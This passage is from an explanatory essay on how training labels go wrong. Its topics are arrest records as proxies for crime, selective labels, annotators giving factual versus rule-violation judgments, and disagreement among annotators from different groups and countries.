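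Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as the safest version of this label, since police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states. Arrest rates differed widely by offence. Police made an arrest in 73% of murders with a white offender and 67% of those with a Black offender. The corresponding rates were 57% and 43% for simple assault, 36% and 19% for robbery, and 27% and 25% for rape.

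White offenders were therefore more likely to face arrest in these data, the opposite of what critics of risk scores usually fear. Geography explains much of the difference. In Nashville, 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 26% in Memphis. Arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar within each city, but Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders.

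Suppose a man in Nashville and a man in Memphis each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. The chance that such an assault leads to an arrest is about 22% in Nashville and 10% in Memphis. A model that learned re-arrest rates and could tell the cities apart would rate the man in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

Police records also leave out crimes that nobody reports, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop.

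Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much group differences in the chance of arrest affect risk scores. They calculated four existing risk scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of similar age and sex with similar arrest records. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences of each type lead to an arrest in each group, and added simulated unrecorded offences to people's histories. When they compared people with similar histories of offending instead of similar arrest records, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points.

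These figures depend on applying national arrest rates to one Texas county and on how the researchers distributed the simulated crimes. They also seem to conflict with the higher arrest rates for white offenders in the 16 states. This may be partly because Zilka and colleagues included drug offences and drunk driving, and used surveys that cover crimes unknown to the police. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS, a much-disputed risk tool, is biased as a measure of reoffending but not of re-arrest. The two arrest studies suggest that the size and even the direction of such a bias depend on the offence and the place.

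Some outcomes avoid part of the problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats studies that predict whether a defendant fails to appear in court as more reliable, because that outcome depends less on local policing.

### Labels that exist only for some cases

Even accurate labels can mislead if they exist for only some people, a problem researchers call selective labels. A court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge released them, and a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it gave them loans.

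Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical in the court's records. In person, the judge can see that 600 of them have steady support at home. If released, 10% of these 600 would reoffend, compared with 50% of the other 400. The judge releases 540 of the first group and 60 of the second, and the court hears of every new offence.

| | Number | Would reoffend if released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 84 | 14% |
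| Detained | 400 | 176 | 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

A model whose only input is the records, trained on the released defendants, predicts a 14% risk for everyone, and a test on other released defendants would confirm that figure. If the court then released everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it would release all 1,000, and 260 would reoffend instead of 84. The judge's reason for releasing someone is a hidden variable, like the type of conversation behind "I know where you live".

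Without assumptions, the outcomes of the 600 released defendants show only that the overall reoffending rate is between 8.4% and 48.4%, because anywhere from none to all of the 400 others might have reoffended. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two assumptions. Among people with the same records, release must be unrelated to the outcome, and people with every kind of record must have some chance of release. The judge in the example violates the first assumption. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker knows nothing beyond the records. For instance, if judges never release people with a certain record, there are no outcomes for that group to reweight.

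Which labels are missing can also depend on the judgment that the model is supposed to improve. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may base treatment decisions on their own prognosis. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that these decisions affect whether anyone finds out if a patient would have recovered. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the setting in which a model makes the decisions and so also determines which labels are available for its next round of training.

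The forum has this problem too if its moderators read only reported comments. A developer who counts every unreported comment as acceptable will teach the model to leave up violations nobody reported.

### Features that reveal group membership

When labels are biased against a group, the effect on a model depends on whether it can distinguish that group from others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets by deliberately corrupting the training labels. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, they relabeled some of the women who had a disease as "no disease". They left the test labels unchanged and measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model detected.

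They also measured how well the other features predicted group membership, using AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. (Ceccon and colleagues call these features "proxies", but they are inputs and not proxy labels.)

| Task and groups | AUC for group membership | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped |
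|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, men and women | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| High income, men and women | 0.935 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.694 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.682 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

A model that can identify women from their X-rays can learn from false labels to underdiagnose only women. If the features reveal little about the group, the false labels lower the model's predictions for everyone, so a small gap between the groups does not mean that the labels did little harm. In the employment data, the model found fewer of the true positives in the advantaged group too.

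When the researchers removed features that reveal group membership, the gap grew more slowly as they flipped more labels. Collecting more examples from the disadvantaged group helped less than one might expect. With 20% of the group's positive labels flipped, leaving the group out of the training data gave an equal or smaller gap than including it in most comparisons, though many of the differences were well within the variation between runs. The errors were artificial, and the original labels used as the standard may have had their own biases.

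Text can reveal group membership almost perfectly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each with a score from 4 to 20, and raised men's scores by an average of b points while lowering women's by the same amount. They trained models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and compared the models' scores for male and female versions of the same application. Their formula for the resulting advantage to men is:

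bias of the model = bias when trained on the original scores + 2b × 0.91

The factor 0.91 is the average difference between the two versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is male. If b is 1, the labels favour men by an extra two points, and the model reproduces 1.82 of them. The paper's remedy is to replace the embeddings with scores on criteria written by experts. Forum comments may likewise reveal a writer's age, region or religion, so a model could learn its annotators' prejudice against a group without receiving group membership as an input.

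### Whether every label is a proxy

One could object that every label is a proxy, so calling a label a proxy is no criticism. In the health-care case, the better label was the number of chronic conditions, but this depends on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor probably have undiagnosed illnesses. Even a perfect measure of illness would be a proxy, because the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and they may not be the sickest.

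Proxies differ in what their errors correlate with. Random errors, such as annotators' slips, average out with enough data, so a model can still learn to rank patients correctly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that with errors of this kind, extra inputs generally improve predictions of the intended quantity too. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that random errors in test labels can make a model look worse than it is. Errors in the cost label made the algorithm look better than it was. They correlated with race, and the algorithm looked fair on cost while it ranked sick Black patients too low.

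Which errors matter also depends on how the predictions are used. If a hospital recorded every bill at half its value, the algorithm would still select the same patients, but a budget based on its predictions would be too small.

A useful criticism of a proxy label therefore identifies what the label's errors correlate with and why that matters for the decision. Checking for such a correlation requires another measure of the intended quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results, but Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the police records they used cannot reveal the full bias in arrests. The forum's developer could ask the moderators to judge a sample of reported and unreported comments, and check whether members report some people's acceptable comments more often than others'.

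## Asking for facts and asking whether a rule was broken

A developer who pays annotators instead of relying on members' reports still has to choose what to ask them. Suppose one of the forum's rules bans obscene language. To collect normative labels, the developer shows annotators the rule and asks whether a comment breaks it. To collect factual labels, the developer asks whether the comment contains obscene language and counts every "yes" as a violation. Factual questions are attractive because the answers seem more objective and other projects can reuse them. If the rule bans only obscene language, both methods should give the same labels.

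Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people reported more violations when asked about facts than when asked whether a rule was broken. Models trained on the factual answers were harsher than human judges. According to Zewe's MIT News article *Study*, the team came across the difference by accident while collecting data for a project on how models can justify their predictions.

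### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four codes based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. An item breaks a code if it has at least one of three features:

| Code | Items | Prohibited features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | Photos of people in various outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
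| Meal, for a school | Photos of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet, for an apartment building | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment, for a discussion forum | Online comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

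None of the features requires specialist knowledge or a judgment about someone's intentions. But many are matters of degree, and people can disagree about, for example, whether a dog is large.

For each code, the team chose 2,000 items in which at least one feature was arguably present. The results therefore apply to items that someone might plausibly object to, not to a random sample of outfits or comments. Twenty annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each item in each condition, so each condition produced 40,000 judgments per code. In all, 3,373 people took part.

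In the factual condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the code or know that anyone would use their answers to judge violations. The researchers counted an annotator's "yes" to any feature as a violation. In the normative condition, annotators read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. No annotator worked in more than one condition for the same code.

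The researchers applied the if-then rule to each annotator's own answers before averaging. This avoids the problem in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, where the developer took a majority vote on each feature before applying the rule. Both groups judged the same items, so any real difference between their labels is a concept shift with no change in the inputs.

### Size and direction of the difference

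For every item, the researchers calculated the share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation. On average, this share was higher in the factual condition for all four codes, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average absolute difference, which ignores direction. It was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and pets. Some of this difference is due to chance. If half of all potential annotators would call an item a violation, two random groups of 20 will differ by 12.5 points on average even when they answer the same question. Chance differences largely cancel out in the averages that keep the direction, so those averages measure the effect better.

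The team also tested each item separately. The share with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among contentious items, defined as those with at least 20% disagreement in the factual condition, the share reached 63.3% for meals.

The figure for comments is no higher than chance would produce, because a test at the usual 5% level flags up to 5% of items when there is no real difference. But the test also misses many real differences. With 20 annotators in each condition, 14 votes for a violation against 10 is not significant, although the gap is 20 percentage points. The average over all 2,000 comments is therefore better evidence of an effect than the number of comments with a significant difference. Comments were also an exception to the pattern for contentious items, since 4.9% of the uncontentious comments differed significantly, a higher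 share than among comments as a whole.

### Telling annotators about the setting

Annotators who read the dress code also learned something about where the outfit would be worn. An outfit may seem more revealing to someone who imagines it in an office than to someone who imagines it at a party. The labels could then differ because context was missing, as with the comment "I know where you live", and not because one group was asked for facts and the other whether a rule was broken.

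To test this, the researchers added a condition in which annotators read about the setting before answering the factual questions. The annotators learned, for example, that the purpose was to identify clothes suitable for an office or school, or dogs suitable for small indoor spaces, but they still did not see the code.

Even with the added context, the factual labels still differed significantly from the normative labels on average, and for up to half of the contentious items. Context did not significantly change the factual labels for meals and pets, the two codes with the largest gaps between factual and normative labels. For comments, where annotators learned that the question was whether a text was respectful, the share of items whose labels differed significantly from the normative condition rose from about 4% to 10%.

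This is good evidence against the simplest version of the context explanation, but the annotators were given only one sentence about the setting, and a moderator knows much more than that about a forum. Annotators in this condition also did not know that a "yes" would count against anyone.

### Harsher models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on items held out of training, using the normative labels as the standard. Whether the normative labels should be the standard is a separate question. They used ResNet-50, a network already trained on a large photo collection, for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. Each model learned to predict the verdict and the three features together.

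Models trained on factual labels were less accurate for all four codes and had higher false-positive rates, meaning they flagged more items as violations that people had judged acceptable. Accuracy tended to fall more on items that annotators in the normative condition disagreed about. Rearranging the screen in the tweet-labelling experiment had no comparable effect on test scores, so whether the question asks about facts or violations seems to matter more than the screen layout.

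A modest difference in labels can reverse a model's decision. Suppose 54% of annotators report a violation for a certain type of comment in the factual condition, and 46% do in the normative condition. A model that predicts the more common answer will remove every such comment if trained on the factual labels and none if trained on the normative ones.

For comparison, the researchers damaged the normative training data in other ways. Switching to factual labels lowered accuracy about as much as adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the training and validation data. The loss is smaller than these figures may suggest. A model can average out many random errors, so 20% label noise usually lowers its accuracy by far less than 20 points. The researchers also kept the same training settings for the smaller datasets, and settings chosen for those datasets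 might have reduced the loss from discarding data.

On comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT while keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by 2.1%. Keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels raised it by 5.5%, and by 6.4% on contentious comments. Balagopalan and colleagues caution that the improvement from normative labels was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and that which of the two models did better varied with the random starting point of training. The results for comments were generally noisy, and for some models the loss from factual labels was significant in one statistical test but not in another. The evidence that switching to normative labels raises accuracy more than using a larger model is therefore weaker than the evidence that factual labels make models harsher. Models trained on factual labels also tended to predict more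 violations when the team repeated the comparison on a large existing dataset of comments.

### Combining answers with "or"

There is a purely arithmetical reason to expect more violations in the factual condition. An annotator there has three chances to say "yes", and a single "yes" is enough. Suppose an item has none of the prohibited features, and an annotator misjudges each feature with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The probability of at least one mistaken "yes" is:

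1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The factual label is then a false violation 27% of the time. An annotator who gives one direct verdict with the same 10% chance of error produces a false violation only 10% of the time. Combining answers with "or" also hides missed features, because a mistaken "yes" to one feature can make up for a mistaken "no" to another:

| Prohibited features actually present | Violations reported, one direct verdict | Violations reported, three answers combined with "or" |
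|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% |

If half of the items have no prohibited feature and the other half have exactly one, the violation rate is 50% from direct verdicts and 59.5% from combined answers. This gap is larger than the one observed for clothing or comments, even though no one in this example judges facts and rules differently. The gap is smaller if a careless annotator tends to make all three mistakes on the same item.

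But the "or" objection predicts no difference in the answers about any single feature, since nothing has been combined at that stage. Balagopalan and colleagues compared these answers, because annotators in the normative condition also marked which features were present. For 11 of the 12 features, annotators reported the feature more often in the factual condition. If each feature were equally likely to go either way, at least 11 of 12 would go in this direction only about 0.3% of the time. (The true probability is somewhat higher, because the same people judged all three features of a code.)

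This comparison has a weakness because annotators in the normative condition gave their verdict and marked the features as reasons for it on the same screen. Someone who had just said that a meal complied with the policy would have contradicted themselves by marking it as high in sugar, so giving a verdict may have made annotators less likely to mark features.

Both explanations can also apply at once. Suppose annotators report each of three features with a probability of 30% in the factual condition and 25% in the normative condition, again independently. If any one feature is enough for a violation, the violation rates are 66% and 58%, so a 5-point difference per feature grows to 8 points in the verdict. Combining the features probably explains part of the gap between verdicts, but something else must explain the gap between single features.

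### The cost of a false accusation

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the item the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether it breaks a rule. A mistaken verdict may harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. Decision theory can express this difference simply.

Let p be the annotator's probability that the item really breaks the rule. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a false accusation, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, here a missed violation. If the annotator says "violation", the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, because the accusation is false with probability 1 − p. If the annotator says "no violation", the expected cost is p × c_FN. Saying "violation" has the lower expected cost when:

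p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold is 0.5 if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, and 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 if a false accusation is three times as bad.

Suppose 20 annotators look at a photo of a fairly big dog. Five of them think there is a 30% chance that it counts as large, nine think 60%, and six think 90%. With a threshold of 0.5, 15 annotators say "yes", but with a threshold of 0.75, only six do. The share who report a violation falls from 75% to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind about the dog. If the photo showed a Great Dane that everyone was 99% sure counted as large, the higher threshold would make no difference.

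This account explains why annotators marked single features less often when they knew that a feature would count against the item. It also explains why information about the setting had little effect, since that information did not attach a penalty to a "yes". The account predicts larger differences for borderline items, which the researchers mostly found, except with comments.

Differences between the codes are harder to explain. The gap was much larger for photos of meals than for clothes or comments, although annotators who are reluctant to harm people should be most lenient about clothes and comments. The meal policy may produce more borderline cases because it uses vaguer terms, such as "high sugar content", which are hard to judge from a photo. Or the penalty for a school lunch may be trivial, and reluctance to harm people may be the wrong explanation or an incomplete one.

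The researchers tentatively ruled out two related explanations. People often respond differently to the same choice in positive and negative wording, but asking some annotators whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference. Neither did asking for the verdict before or after annotators marked the features. Earlier studies of jurors had suggested that order might matter. In one classic experiment, by Simon and Mahan, jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. Both checks used only a subsample of the data, however, so they could have missed a small effect.

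*Excuse Validation*, by Turri and Blouw, provides independent support for the idea. It reports seven experiments about people who break a rule through no fault of their own. Roughly half of the participants denied that anyone had broken a rule, apparently to avoid blaming someone who did not deserve it. This shows that reluctance to blame can affect what looks like a factual statement. But unlike the photos of dogs and lunches, these stories gave the protagonists an excuse. A later cross-cultural study by Turri, with the same main title, also left the cause of the effect open.

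Annotators may also have considered the code's purpose. A meal with a few fried onions contains fried food, but someone who thinks of the policy as a way to keep children healthy may not call the meal a violation. People judge rule-breaking by a rule's purpose as well as its wording, and *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models do the same. An annotator who reasons this way will report fewer violations even if they aren't afraid of harming someone.

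Balagopalan told Zewe that the team had not explicitly tested why the difference occurs. One possible test would keep the code the same and vary the penalty. If annotators are weighing the consequences of mistakes, they should report fewer violations when the penalty for a large dog is eviction than when it is a polite letter. An explanation based on the code's purpose gives no obvious reason for their answers to change.

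### A different meaning of "descriptive"

Balagopalan and colleagues call their factual labels "descriptive", but *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the word differently. In that paper, "descriptive" tasks encourage annotators to give their own opinions, and "prescriptive" tasks ask everyone to apply one view set out in guidelines. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels in this sense, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

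Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all of them labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. Another said whether it met the criteria for hate speech and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the question about criteria with only a short definition. The table includes a version of kappa, the measure of agreement that allows for chance:

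| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Mentioning criteria did not by itself make annotators agree more. Those who had only a short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their own opinions, and over much the same tweets. This suggests that when a forum's only rule is "Be respectful to other users at all times", annotators will mostly apply their own standards.

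The two studies differ in what they compare and what they measure. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive in their own sense, because annotators in both say what a tweet is like without deciding whether it violates a policy. The distinction is a fine one, since saying that a tweet meets the criteria for hate speech comes close to condemning it. Röttger and colleagues measured how much annotators agree with each other, while Balagopalan and colleagues measured how many violations they report. These can change independently, so annotators with detailed guidelines might agree almost perfectly about which comments contain obscene language and still produce more violation labels than moderators would.

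Detailed guidelines might nevertheless narrow the gap between factual and normative labels. If a dress code defines a short skirt as one ending more than ten centimetres above the knee, fewer skirts are borderline, so a cautious threshold has less effect. Neither study tested this, though Balagopalan and colleagues call for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

In *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, Heineking (2024) tested Röttger's contrast by having a language model, Flan-T5, simulate ten annotators with different social backgrounds and judge 10,000 passages of fan fiction. The simulated annotators agreed more when asked to check for listed examples of abuse than when asked whether the text called for a warning. Heineking left for future work whether human annotators would respond the same way.

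### How far the result carries

All the annotators worked on one crowdsourcing platform and lived in the United States or Canada. The researchers released the tasks for each condition in successive batches, so different kinds of workers may have ended up in different conditions. But the difference between conditions remained when the researchers controlled for the demographic information they had.

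The codes were simple and imaginary, and nobody lost a home or an account because of an annotator's judgment. Real moderators' mistakes have consequences, but these don't necessarily make moderators more lenient. A moderator who worries most about leaving a death threat online has a threshold below 0.5 and may report more violations than a neutral observer. The experiment shows that factual and normative labels can differ considerably, but the difference may not be in the same direction for every rule.

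Zewe's article suggests that the same effect could make a model's predictions of reoffending too strict and lead to higher bail or longer sentences. That goes well beyond the evidence, because such models usually learn from arrest records rather than annotators' descriptions. Balagopalan and colleagues found a few systems that rely on factual labels for normative purposes, including one that checks clothing on construction sites and one that monitors online exams. However, they found no public example of a system that automates verdicts from factual labels alone.

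No direct replication with human annotators seems to have appeared. The team told Zewe that it wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, and to try fine-tuning models on a small number of normative labels. The models in the original study are small by current standards. A developer today might give a large language model the forum's rules and ask for a verdict without training it on any labels, which raises the question of whether language models show the same difference between factual answers and verdicts.

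The closest parallel is *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). It tested six language models on 500 conversations between users and AI systems, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Each model judged compliance with each rule in a separate request, and also with the whole set at once. Since breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, the separate judgments can be combined with "or".

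Judging each rule separately and combining the results was usually harsher than judging all the rules at once. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the whole set of rules. With two rules, the two methods disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the model. With all 57 rules, they disagreed on 40% to 80%.

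Combining noisy answers would produce some of this growth. If a model wrongly reports a violation of each rule 1% of the time, independently, 57 separate judgments will include at least one false violation 44% of the time. But Liao and colleagues also asked the models to list a verdict for each rule while judging the whole set, and the models were more lenient about individual rules than when judging each one separately. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for between 65% and 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. The overall verdict nearly always followed from the listed ones, so the models were applying "or" correctly.

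This resembles the human result for 11 of 12 features, but it is not a replication, because both of the models' tasks asked about violations. It suggests that judging parts separately can produce harsher verdicts than judging the whole, even when the question does not switch from facts to rules. The same could be true of people, but annotators in the factual condition saw all three features together, and those who marked the features before giving a verdict were not significantly harsher than those who marked them afterwards.

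In one study that asked language models about both facts and norms, the difference went the other way. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police*", showed 928 home surveillance videos to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers asked the models whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had identified a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. With GPT-4's many refusals excluded, GPT-4 reported a crime in 0.5% of its responses, Gemini in none and Claude in 12%, but they recommended calling the police in about 20%, 45% and 45%, respectively.

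These results do not contradict the experiment with people, because there is no rule that one should call the police exactly when a crime is happening. A resident might reasonably call about a stranger who is trying door handles. The threshold formula allows for the reversal. If missing a burglary is three times as bad as a false alarm, calling the police makes sense above a probability of 25%. But the models' low rate of reporting crimes may also have come from training that discouraged them from accusing people in images. All three models are also now several generations old.

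Language models may lack the restraint that people show. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared how people and language models respond to violations of social norms, and found that the models were consistently more punitive and more inclined to intervene. A developer who replaces human annotators with a language model therefore cannot assume that asking it for verdicts instead of facts will produce judgments as lenient as people's.

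## Differences in who judges, when, and in what situation

Even when the question is settled, the forum's developer may get different answers depending on who judges a comment, when they judge it and what is at stake. People may apply different standards, have different information, or waver from one occasion to the next. Collecting more labels of the same kind averages out the wavering, but not the differences in standards or information.

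### Asking the same person again

A difference between two groups or situations is hard to interpret without knowing how much answers vary when nothing changes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this by repeatedly asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly relatives who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients or features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. Of 82 recruits, 52 gave enough answers for the analysis.

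Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were controversial. The researchers defined stability as the share of a participant's answers to a pair that matched their more common choice, so it runs from 50% to 100%. Average stability was at least 99% for each easy pair and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

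Even with a stability of 86%, people contradict themselves fairly often. If someone gives their usual answer with probability s each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s), which is 24% when s is 0.86. Participants varied widely in their stability, and accounting for this lowers the average to about 20%. So if a researcher asks people a controversial question in two different situations and a fifth of them change their answer, all of those changes may be due to this instability rather than to the situation.

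Carelessness does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. On controversial pairs, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 or 7 for all answers to the same pair. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated the weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On controversial pairs, participants' answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were close, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores. The errors in such labels are thus concentrated in the closest cases.

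The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different participants agreed on 73.4%. Even models trained on answers generated by a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%, so some of the disagreement between sessions comes from having only 60 answers to learn from. The comparison between people is also rough, because each of those models learned from all of a participant's sessions. Despite these limits, the results suggest that one person's answers on two days can differ nearly as much as two people's answers.

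### Members of a targeted group and outsiders

If one group of annotators is consistently stricter than another, wavering cannot explain it, because wavering has no particular direction. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in toxicity ratings. They used 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic. All 828 annotators lived in the United States.

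Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts in the full dataset, which also includes versions with added conversation. Some of this disagreement is due to chance. If every annotator has an 80% probability of calling a certain post toxic, two panels of three annotators from the same group will reach different majority judgments about it 19% of the time.

The direction of the differences varied with the group a post was about. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Jewish people, outsiders alone called a post toxic more often than members alone did. These two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. A developer could not correct outsiders' labels by lowering all their ratings, because that would worsen the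 labels for posts about Asian people.

Members and outsiders could have the same standards and still produce these results. The question was whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets. A member can start from their own reaction, while an outsider has to predict other people's reactions and may do so badly. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that heightened sensitivity towards some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm.

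Missing conversational context does not explain the gap between group members and outsiders. The researchers had GPT-4o write a preceding comment and a reply for each post, in a harmful and a harmless version, and collected new ratings for the 4,302 versions that passed a quality check. With this context, members and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on every other group. The context tended to shift verdicts from acceptable to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people or women, and from toxic to acceptable for posts about the other groups. Real conversations might have different effects from invented ones.

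To measure how much using the wrong annotators reduces accuracy, the team trained the same small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on different labels and tested it on 669 other posts, with members' labels as the standard. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels and 74.9% after training on a majority vote of both. Without any of this training, it was 64.3%. Training on outsiders' labels therefore produced most of the improvement. It got about 19 fewer test posts right than training on members' labels, a difference small enough that a different test set could change it noticeably.

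### Annotators from different countries

A forum with members around the world also has to decide where its annotators should come from. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English-language comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment.

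With the lowest point of the scale counted as 0, average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in a region comprising China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (0.80 in both), and highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained after the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. They were somewhat smaller among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language, but did not disappear, so different understandings of the word "offensive" probably do not fully explain them.

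This is better evidence of different standards than the ratings by members and outsiders, because participants judged offensiveness instead of predicting a particular group's reaction. Other explanations are possible. All participants described their English as highly proficient, but someone who learned English in Cairo may still miss an American joke, and people from different cultures may use rating scales differently. Age might also partly explain the Chinese participants' unusually low ratings, since two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, a larger share than elsewhere, but the regional pattern held without them.

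Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. Some of the individual variation was related to moral values. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on moral concerns and found that those who scored a point above their country's average on care, the concern to avoid harming others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A country's average care score had no significant effect.

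The country annotators come from can matter because averaging ratings does not remove a standard that the whole pool shares, as in the case of the stricter annotators. If 11 annotators from one country rate each comment and the developer averages their ratings, the individual component shrinks from 39.5 to about 3.6, the same size as the country and region components combined.

### From Reddit to Twitch

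When a developer moves a model to another website, the people, rules, language and available context can all change together. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, studied a move between Reddit and Twitch, where viewers chat while watching live video. They collected 4,583 comments on which Twitch moderators had acted, and added an equal number of unmoderated comments for training and testing. They then trained models to tell moderated from unmoderated comments on each site and tested them on both:

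| Trained on | Tested on | F1, comment alone | F1, with earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Twitch | Reddit | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Twitch | Twitch | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Reddit | Twitch | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Twitch model transferred well to Reddit, but the Reddit model transferred badly to Twitch, although the Twitch training set was only about a sixth the size of the Reddit one. The Reddit model may have been useless on Twitch. When half of the test comments are violations, a model that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and catches every violation, which gives an F1 of 0.67 for the violation class. The paper describes its scores as macro averages, which normally cover both classes, so the match with the Reddit model's score could be a coincidence. The score of 0.99 on Reddit also looks too high, given that Kim and colleagues reached only 0.81 with models of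 single Reddit forums. Moderated and unmoderated comments in the Reddit data may have differed in ways that had little to do with the rules.

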